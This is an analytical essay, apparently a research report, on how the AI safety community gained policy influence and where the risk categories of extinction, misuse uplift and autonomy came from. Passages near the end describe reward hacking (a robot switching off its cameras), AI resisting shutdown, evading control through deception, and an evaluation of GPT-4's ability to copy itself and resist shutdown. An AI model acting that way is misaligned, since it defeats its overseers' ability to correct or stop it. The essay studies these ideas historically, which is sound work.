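This sum works with only two groups, but 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. This suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left the mixed authors out of the homophily figures or assigned each of them to the nearer side. If they left them out, the headline result omits about half of the researchers, the ones most likely to work across the divide.

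The separation is still much greater than chance would produce. If the same authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, only about half of the links would have been within one field, and links between the fields would have been about three times as common as they are.

A second measure is the share of author pairs connected by a chain of no more than five co-author links. It was 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors. This supports the critics, since it means safety authors form the tighter network. But it was 16.9% for one author from each field, so by this measure an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. With chains of up to seven links, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields was no longer statistically significant.

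Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with a division between safety and ethics.

A more serious limitation of the study as evidence about the safety community is that most of its "safety" authors are outside that community. The keywords include robustness, explainability and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), which attract many researchers with no connection to effective altruism or the rationalist forums. The study classed 9,634 authors as purely safety, almost nine times the 1,100 full-time equivalents in the field-size estimate. It also excluded preprints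 and forum posts, where much of the community's work appears. Finally, it does not compare safety and ethics with another pair of specialities, such as computer vision and robotics, which might be just as separate.

In a survey by Bo and her co-authors, technical researchers reported working with other disciplines less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. This is limited evidence about the safety community, because "technical" again includes researchers outside it.

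The best evidence that the community is socially concentrated is still first-hand description, such as Transformer's account of researchers who share funders, employers and homes. Members seem to recognise this, since several experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, listed insularity among the movement's mistakes. The community is probably close-knit, but nobody has yet measured whether it is more so than other young specialities of similar size.

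### What they believe

For the FAR.AI project, an interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked when AI might reach human level, how it could cause an existential catastrophe and what the field should do about it. The experts opposed the standard views more than the interviewer had expected. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily disagree with it, because not every subject came up in every interview. Some interviewees worried more about extreme inequality, the gradual loss of human influence or the collapse of institutions, which are closer to the concerns of the democratic critics.

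The experts were similarly split over the technology. Seven thought the first human-level AI would not differ radically from the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different.

The interviewer looked for a variety of opinions, which would tend to increase disagreement among the experts. But nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and unusually pessimistic safety organisation, was available, and everyone invited already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, which would tend to reduce it. The interviews therefore show how much safety experts who take the risk seriously disagree with each other, but not how many thoughtful people would dismiss it.

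A newer survey has the same limitation. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability that humanity would become extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, from any cause. Their median answer was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so nobody thought the danger negligible. Their priorities also differed from the stereotype of their field. Forty-three wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for instance to create a permanent authoritarian state, while the respondents on average leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over.

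One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, circulated memos by prominent members of the group and then reported the result as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied, agreeing that the invitations favoured a certain outlook but doubting that the memos had much influence. Another commenter listed several camps with different views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic.

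The summit guests agreed much more closely about timing than AI researchers do. When they estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, the middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of answers to a similar question about full automation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120, according to one reader's estimate from the published chart. The wording and more than two years of rapid progress in AI explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

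The safety community's priorities also differ greatly from those of other AI researchers. The community is organised around existential risk, but only 3% of AI researchers in one survey gave an answer about it when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. The other 97% do not necessarily dismiss the risk, since a researcher can think extinction possible and still worry more about something else.

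Longtermism describes the wider community's shared views less well. In the AE Studio survey, only about 25% of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, although they expected more than 40% of members to agree. As a group, they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk, even though the largest funders have favoured AI risk. The alignment researchers were more united on policy, and over 60% favoured pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. In a test of moral attitudes, both groups scored low on attachment to tradition and high on compassion, which fits with how few conservatives they contain.

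Safety researchers broadly agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that preventing a catastrophe is worth devoting a career to. They disagree about how one would happen, how likely it is and which work would help.

Safety and ethics researchers may also disagree less about the dangers than their public arguments suggest. Bo and her co-authors asked their 93 respondents to rate four scenarios, including human extinction and biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring. They compared how technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers rated the seriousness of each risk and the likelihood that it had already happened. When each scenario was considered separately, the groups differed significantly only on whether AI was already eroding the world's smaller languages. The groups were small, and people who attend a conference on "safe and ethical" AI are probably friendlier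 to the other side than most. The groups disagreed more clearly about method. Sociotechnical researchers valued interviews, experiments and other studies of people more highly than technical researchers did. These two groups may therefore agree that a harm matters but disagree about what would count as evidence of it.

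## By what routes did the community gain influence?

To show that the safety community controlled the agenda, critics have to trace its money, people and expertise to particular decisions, because a small, close-knit group may have no influence. The weakest evidence shows access, meaning that members of the community could put their views to the decision-makers. Stronger evidence shows participation, meaning that they contributed to a particular decision, for instance by drafting text. The strongest evidence shows effect, meaning that the decision would have been different without them. Journalists have documented plenty of access and some participation, but have rarely shown an effect.

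### Money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Since January 2024 it has put more than $205 million into groups "navigating transformative AI", according to the publication Transformer, which it also funds. The recipients include non-profits, universities and individual researchers. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on donors who worry about advanced AI.

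The grants with the clearest connection to government went to think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), almost the centre's entire funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million to RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government for 75 years. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money, according to the donors' own record of the gift, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). He divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a research centre on China and a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

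Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), put the total for 2023 at $16 million in a letter to Matheny. An earlier gift, in April, would therefore have been about $5.5 million. When Open Philanthropy added another $2.5 million, it said it was impressed by Matheny's past work in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House. His government career came before the RAND money. The Examiner argues similarly that donors often choose people who already agree with them. A grant to such a person leaves his views unchanged but pays for staff, training and publications that make them easier for officials to find.

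Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had much less time to make a difference. It opened in February 2022, and its staff resigned that November as the exchange collapsed, a few weeks before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics. Some of its grants may have helped people who became influential later, but the fund was gone before the American and British government decisions that critics cite most.

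Other interests were spending heavily too. In 2022 the five largest American technology companies put almost $69 million into federal lobbying, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). More recently, Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backing the AI industry, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Coefficient Giving's money mostly pays for research and training, so these sums are not directly comparable, but they show that officials were also hearing from well-funded people on the other side.

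### The founding of the laboratories

Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, and its then head, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Before that funding, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had been part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Seats on OpenAI's board gave people with ties to the community formal power over a leading laboratory. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and VentureBeat reported that every board member who was not an employee had connections to effective altruism. Two of them were Helen Toner of CSET and Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND. The board's stated reason was Altman's lack of candour, and it did not accuse him of building anything dangerous. He returned within a week,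 and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The episode shows that the community's members had real power at OpenAI but could not keep it once employees and investors objected.

The community was connected to Anthropic from the start. Moskovitz was a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, and FTX later held a $500 million stake. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly also worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. This is participation in founding a company rather than a demonstrated effect, because nobody has shown that Anthropic's founders could not have raised the first $124 million elsewhere.

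### Careers

The community also trains people and helps them find jobs. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation co-founded by William MacAskill, tells readers that few jobs may do more good than securing the most advanced AI systems, as VentureBeat noted. Applications to MATS, a training programme for newcomers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. The evaluator METR has hired people from 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving and the AI companies whose models it tests.

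Paul Christiano's career crosses most of these boundaries. He worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He now leads safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models. His wife is a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

Jason Matheny has ties to the community, and his career also gives officials good reasons to listen to him. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) lists posts at Oxford University and the World Bank, then the directorship of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He then founded CSET, led White House policy on technology and national security, and took over RAND in July 2022. VentureBeat, relaying a report by Politico, called him a well-known effective altruist. He also joined the trust that can appoint part of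 Anthropic's board. VentureBeat reported that his term there would end on 31 December 2023, though Cruz wrote in September 2024 as if he were still a trustee.

### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit then about a year old, selected and trained fellows for such placements. Open Philanthropy was its first funder. By Lazzaro's account of the report, fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay people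 who work temporarily in government.

In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to help write rules for an industry that had placed them there. Horizon replied in the same article that its programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it does not screen applicants for their ideology. The two statements are compatible, because a programme with no ideological test can still attract mainly people who share its funder's worries, who are the most likely to apply.

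The placements show that fellows had access to influential offices. To show that they influenced legislation, a critic would need to identify a clause that a fellow wrote and that the senator would not otherwise have wanted. Lazzaro names offices but no clauses, and Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law. The programme may matter more over a longer period. Founders Pledge's donor recommendation page, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service.

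### Why officials had few other places to turn

Haas expected governments to rely on specialists when they cannot judge a technical problem for themselves. The US government was in that position in March 2023, when Matheny (2023) warned the Senate in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* that the expertise for assessing AI systems was concentrated in the private sector. Officials could ask the companies that made the models, but those companies had products to sell. Universities had shown little interest and lacked the money to train comparable models. That left a few non-profits, many of which the community had founded or funded.

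Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technologies, gave VentureBeat much the same explanation. He said that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the area had probably dealt with them. If he is right, an official who had never heard of effective altruism and was looking for experienced people would still have ended up with many of the same names. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists three witnesses for a September 2023 hearing on emerging threats, including one from RAND and one from CSET, both recipients of Open Philanthropy's money.

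The British government drew on the same community for its Frontier AI Taskforce. The advisory board it announced in September 2023 included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, and the first outside partners included METR's predecessor and the Center for AI Safety. But the board also included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and a senior doctor. Although its members helped decide how to test models, their appointment cannot explain why ministers created the taskforce, because the government had promised it £100 million in April, five months before announcing the board.

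### The RAND case

RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI is the best-documented example of the community taking part in a government decision. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its disputed provision, section 4.2, required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. The definition in the Federal Register (2023) gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These resemble the risks in the companies' frameworks.

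Developers of such models had to report their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models do something dangerous. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

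Six weeks earlier, Jeff Alstott of RAND, who had previously worked in the White House, had put six proposals to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, argued that existing models could already help non-state actors carry out biological attacks, and that a lone attacker might eventually be able to start a pandemic. Cruz later claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, but a comparison of the two texts shows that this is an exaggeration.

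| Alstott's proposal | Section 4.2 of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second; planned customer checks cover foreigners only |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations report how they protect them |
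| Independent assessors review the models, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Developers report their own test results; no power to hold a model back |
| A legal safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | No equivalent |
| Gene-synthesis providers check their customers | Not in section 4.2; the order deals with gene synthesis elsewhere |
| Someone screens synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Not in section 4.2; the order deals with gene synthesis elsewhere |

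The order also set a higher threshold for clusters than Alstott's text did. The best AI chips of 2023 could perform at most about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach about 4 × 10¹⁹, less than half of the order's figure. Both texts cover largely the same subjects, but the government changed most of the duties to act in Alstott's text into duties to report.

RAND accepts that it contributed to the executive order. According to Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter, Matheny said days before the signing that RAND had assisted the White House, and a spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported a larger role, in which Alstott and others supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. Nevo found Politico's tone conspiratorial. He told VentureBeat that RAND had given policymakers research and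 analysis for decades, saying "It is literally what we do", and that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order.

Whether the provision would have existed without RAND is harder to establish, because several other people wanted something like it. In July 2023, companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised the White House they would share safety information. Fortune (2023) described the order as making that standard legally binding. Nevo pointed out that the same promises already covered the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nevo works for RAND, but he was citing promises the White House had published months earlier.

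Biden was interested as well. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups at several more (Fortune, 2023). His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, called him "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) quotes aides who said that former president Barack Obama also helped to draft the order. With so many contributors, knowing that someone helped with the draft is not enough to tell how much of the result was due to them.

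The president also needed a legal basis, and he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Alstott's testimony doesn't mention. At a U.S. House hearing, a member from South Carolina said that the attorneys general of 20 states had argued that the act gave him no such authority. A president less interested in AI could have received the same drafts from RAND and avoided the legal risk.

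RAND most plausibly influenced the order's details. The figure of 10²⁶ operations appears in Alstott's testimony and then in the order, and such an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the number could have come from either side. Work on the order had been under way for months, and Alstott knew the people in the White House, so he may have been repeating a number that officials had already chosen. Dated drafts would settle the matter. They would show that RAND had an effect if the drafts from before its contribution had no reporting duty, or a different threshold, and the later ones used RAND's wording. Cruz asked RAND for an account of its role and the names of everyone involved, which would have helped to establish what it contributed.

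Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. In spring 2026, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, now wanted companies to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped talk Trump out of signing an order in May. Within weeks, Trump nevertheless signed Executive Order 14409, which expands voluntary government oversight of advanced models without requiring a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

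An administration that campaigns against effective altruism therefore adopted a similar policy once a model frightened its officials. This makes it more likely that the US government would eventually have wanted some such oversight, no matter who had advised Biden. It is weak evidence about 2023, when no model had yet alarmed officials as much and the case for oversight depended more on expert warnings.

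### A stronger case: the chip controls

The best candidate for a demonstrated effect is the Biden administration's decision in October 2022 to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, which critics of AI safety mention less often. Ben Buchanan, who helped design the policy, described its origins in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He had argued in a 2020 article that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. A paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who later founded Anthropic, had convinced him. It showed how predictably AI models improve when trained with more computing power.

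Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny then hired him from CSET for the White House. In Buchanan's account, a handful of people who arrived in 2021 shared this conviction while their superiors were busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, listened to their case, and the administration adopted the controls in 2022.

The causal link is much clearer here than in RAND's case. The idea was on record before the policy, its author moved into a job where he could promote it, and few others in government were paying attention. The ChatGPT boom cannot explain the decision, because ChatGPT came out a month later.

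This episode is still uncertain evidence of the community's influence. Buchanan was describing his own success, and the controls also fit an older aim of slowing China's military. He stressed that nobody needed to believe in AGI to support them, since the official justification concerned uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking. It is also unclear whether he was acting for the community. Georgetown paid his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, and Buchanan told the Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The episode does show that a few specialists could change American policy on AI, but it concerned exports and did not add extinction or autonomy to anyone's list of risks.

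### Defeats

In California, the community had one of its clearest chances to turn its concerns into binding law. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose their safety practices.

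New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have imposed transparency duties on frontier AI companies, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The community lost the stricter rules both times, but the legislation was still about catastrophic risk from frontier models. The same thing had happened to Alstott's proposals. This pattern fits the narrower version of the agenda claim, in which a group influences what governments discuss without getting the decisions it wants.

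By 2026 some people in the field were questioning how the community sought influence. The magazine Transformer argued that it had tried to regulate the industry through a few well-connected experts behind closed doors, "and it's not working". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that the community's concerns would be left out unless it took ordinary politics seriously. The commentator Anton Leicht disagreed. He thought the community's best assets were its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and he feared that a popular movement would end up dropping extinction to make room for other people's complaints. He has some reason to worry, because a 2025 poll cited in the article found that extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

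## Where did extinction, misuse uplift and autonomy come from as categories?

If the safety community set the agenda, each category should appear in its writings before it appears in a company's policy. The period to search ends with the first three company frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024).

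Authorship also matters, and counting authors from the community requires a rule about who belongs to it. The narrow count below includes only authors who worked at the time for one of the community's own organisations, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Open Philanthropy or the Alignment Research Center. The broad count adds authors with another known tie: a job at such an organisation before or afterwards, a grant or advisory role, earlier writing on the long-term dangers of AI, or a role in founding Anthropic. The broad count tends to favour the critics because it includes ties formed later.

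### Extinction: an old worry and a newer priority

The worry that machines might escape human control is about fifty years older than the community. Alan Turing, then at the University of Manchester, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener of MIT, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published an essay on the same danger. Wang quotes his warning that the "dominance of the machine" comes nearer as machines become more efficient. Wiener also described what researchers now call the alignment problem, writing that if people start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

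The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described in 1965 how machines could far surpass human intelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early.

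The three men could not have got the idea from a community that did not exist yet. But they did not found a field of research or argue that the danger deserved more money or talent than other problems. That argument is much newer, and it came from a handful of people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with money from two technology entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. It originally aimed to build superhuman AI quickly. Yudkowsky soon concluded that such an AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to preventing that danger. In 2002 Nick Bostrom published a paper that defined and classified existential risks. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among them and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. The paper appeared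 in a journal that had recently dropped the word "transhumanism" from its title. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with early funding from James Martin, a writer on the computer industry.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the priority claim its fullest form. The book argued that an AI could be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence would not by itself make it benevolent. Almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If one system pulled far ahead of its rivals, people might have no chance to correct a mistake, so they would have to work out how to control the system before anyone built it. The priority claim depends heavily on this last step, because if dangerous systems arrived gradually and failed in small ways first, engineers could learn from the failures, as they do with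 aircraft, and the case for starting decades early would be weaker.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then gave the argument the standing in computer science that Bostrom and Yudkowsky lacked. He had made his name in mainstream AI, outside the community, before he began to warn the public about loss of control in 2014. In 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose main funder, Open Philanthropy, was part of the community. The community also organised wider endorsement through the Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. In 2015 the institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. More than 8,000 people signed it, and the institute then gave out research grants, mostly with money from Elon Musk.

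Academic accounts of the field's origins broadly agree with this history. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety to old fears of a technological "singularity" and to the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure, and notes the interest of philanthropic organisations devoted to existential risk. It gives research on algorithmic fairness a separate history, beginning with data-mining researchers who noticed bias. Journalists at ProPublica then investigated the risk scores that American courts used before trial, and a small workshop grew into a conference. If the two subfields did have separate origins, their lists of harms were separate from the start, and companies later had to choose which list to tie to their release decisions.

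### Misuse uplift: a loan from biosecurity

Governments and biologists worked out most of the reasoning behind misuse uplift before anyone applied it to AI. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms, and agreed on limits for their own experiments. The focus moved from accidents to deliberate attacks after 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. A National Research Council committee chaired by Gerald Fink then recommended that scientists have certain kinds of experiment reviewed before starting them. The US government set up an advisory board on biosecurity and, in 2012, during a dispute over whether to publish two studies of bird flu, told federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins.

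"Dual-use research of concern" is the policy term for legitimate research whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. Reviewers ask what the work would make possible, whatever the researchers intend, and how much it would add to what an attacker could already find. AI developers ask much the same about their models under frontier safety frameworks. The community cannot have originated this reasoning, because it predates effective altruism, which took shape only around 2010. Open Philanthropy later became an important funder of biosecurity, so the histories of biosecurity and effective altruism have overlapped since the mid-2010s.

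The community's main contribution was to apply the idea of dual use to AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might use the technology within about five years. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) chaired the workshop, and the Future of Life Institute funded part of the work.

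The community led the project but did not write the report alone. The narrow count includes 12 of the 26 authors (46%), with seven from FHI, four from CSER and one from Open Philanthropy. The broad count adds five, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, for a total of 17 (65%). The remaining nine came from a security firm, a defence think tank, a digital rights group and universities, and included Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at Bath known for her work on AI ethics.

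The contents match today's thresholds less well than one would expect. Brundage and his co-authors divided the threats into three domains:

- Digital security, for example automated hacking and phishing messages tailored to each victim.
- Physical security, for example attacks with drones or the deliberate crashing of driverless cars.
- Political security, for example mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos.

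The report's domains do not include biological and chemical weapons. It discusses them mainly in an appendix, as older dual-use technologies from which AI researchers might learn, and only one of the 36 workshop participants was listed with an organisation devoted to biological risk. The report called the most massive harms the least likely because it expected governments and large companies to be the first to get good defences. Its political domain includes surveillance and manipulation, which many scholars of AI ethics also study.

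"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in early 2018, left out algorithmic bias for a reason that directly contradicts the critics' account. It said that work on the social effects of AI had so far paid more attention to unintended harms such as bias than to deliberate attacks, and it aimed to fill that gap. It also excluded mass unemployment and competitive races between developers, calling such threats "real, important, and urgent" but outside its scope. A congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a report for the Department of Homeland Security had already raised the subject of malicious use.

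A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI put the idea into practice with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It released only a small version, saying that people could use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated when to publish. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei, Clark and Brundage, by then at OpenAI, helped write the February announcement, so people connect the 2018 report to the company's decision. But the harms they named were fraud and disinformation, and nobody suggested that GPT-2 could help kill thousands of people.

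The clearest warning about AI and weapons of mass destruction came from outside the community. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three co-authors reported in Nature Machine Intelligence that an AI model designed to find safe drugs could just as easily propose toxic compounds suitable for weapons. Urbina and Sean Ekins worked for a small American drug-discovery company, Filippa Lentzos studied biosecurity at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi worked at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The company had done the work for a Spiez conference on new technologies and arms control. None of the four belongs to the safety community under either rule. Their paper suggests that specialists in chemical and biological weapons would have recognised the risk from AI without that community, though it concerned a specialised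 scientific model and not a chatbot.

The concept of misuse uplift came from arms-control and biosecurity experts, and in 2023 AI company leaders with ties to the community applied it to language models. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI studied risks including the "proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons" and recruited specialists in chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk to test the model. That July Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks.

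### Autonomy: from cleaning robots to self-replication

The research history of autonomy risk begins with a paper whose authors kept their distance from talk of extinction. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real AI system. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office cleaning robot:

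1. Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
2. Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own cameras.
3. Scalable oversight: it has to tell rubbish from lost property, but people can check its judgement only occasionally.
4. Safe exploration: it experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. Distributional shift: it applies habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

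The first two problems arise when designers give a system the wrong objective. The third arises when checking the right objective requires too many resources, the fourth while the system is learning, and the fifth when its surroundings change. Amodei and his co-authors expected all five to matter more as systems became more autonomous, because people cannot always correct or oversee a machine that directly controls an industrial process.

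Roytburg and Miller treat "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as the step that turned the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical programme. For example, they connect its problem of side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that sacrifices everything else to making paperclips. The paper, however, placed FHI and MIRI in a separate "futurist community", contrasted that community's philosophical approach with its own experimental one, and said that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". It also stated strong support for work on fairness, privacy and economic effects.

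On the narrow count, none of the six authors belonged to the community. Three worked at Google Brain, and one each at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. On the broad count, four did. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and he and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford had written about AI safety before. Amodei and Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic. The acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the effective altruism movement, alongside senior Google engineers such as Jeff Dean and Peter Norvig. In 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers. Roytburg and Miller are therefore right about the connection, but the paper also drew on a large body of ordinary machine learning research, and readers can accept any of its five problems without holding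 a view about extinction.

The five problems can also cover everyday harms. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, and Roel Dobbe matched three of the five problems with real cases to show which difficulties in deployed systems the original framework did not adequately address. Their method suggests that the definition of an accident was wide enough to include biased or badly tested products. The later thresholds left such products out because autonomy came to mean something narrower.

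In this narrower sense, autonomy meant a model's ability to keep itself running, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself. OpenAI traced the concept of self-copying software back at least to the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. The safety community added a reason to expect such behaviour from a capable AI that nobody had designed as a worm. Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If so, the ability to do these things is an early sign of danger.

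Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the concern about autonomy into a test. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI, led its evaluations team, ARC Evals, which later became METR. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The team connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then examined whether the model could make money, set up new copies and become harder to shut down.

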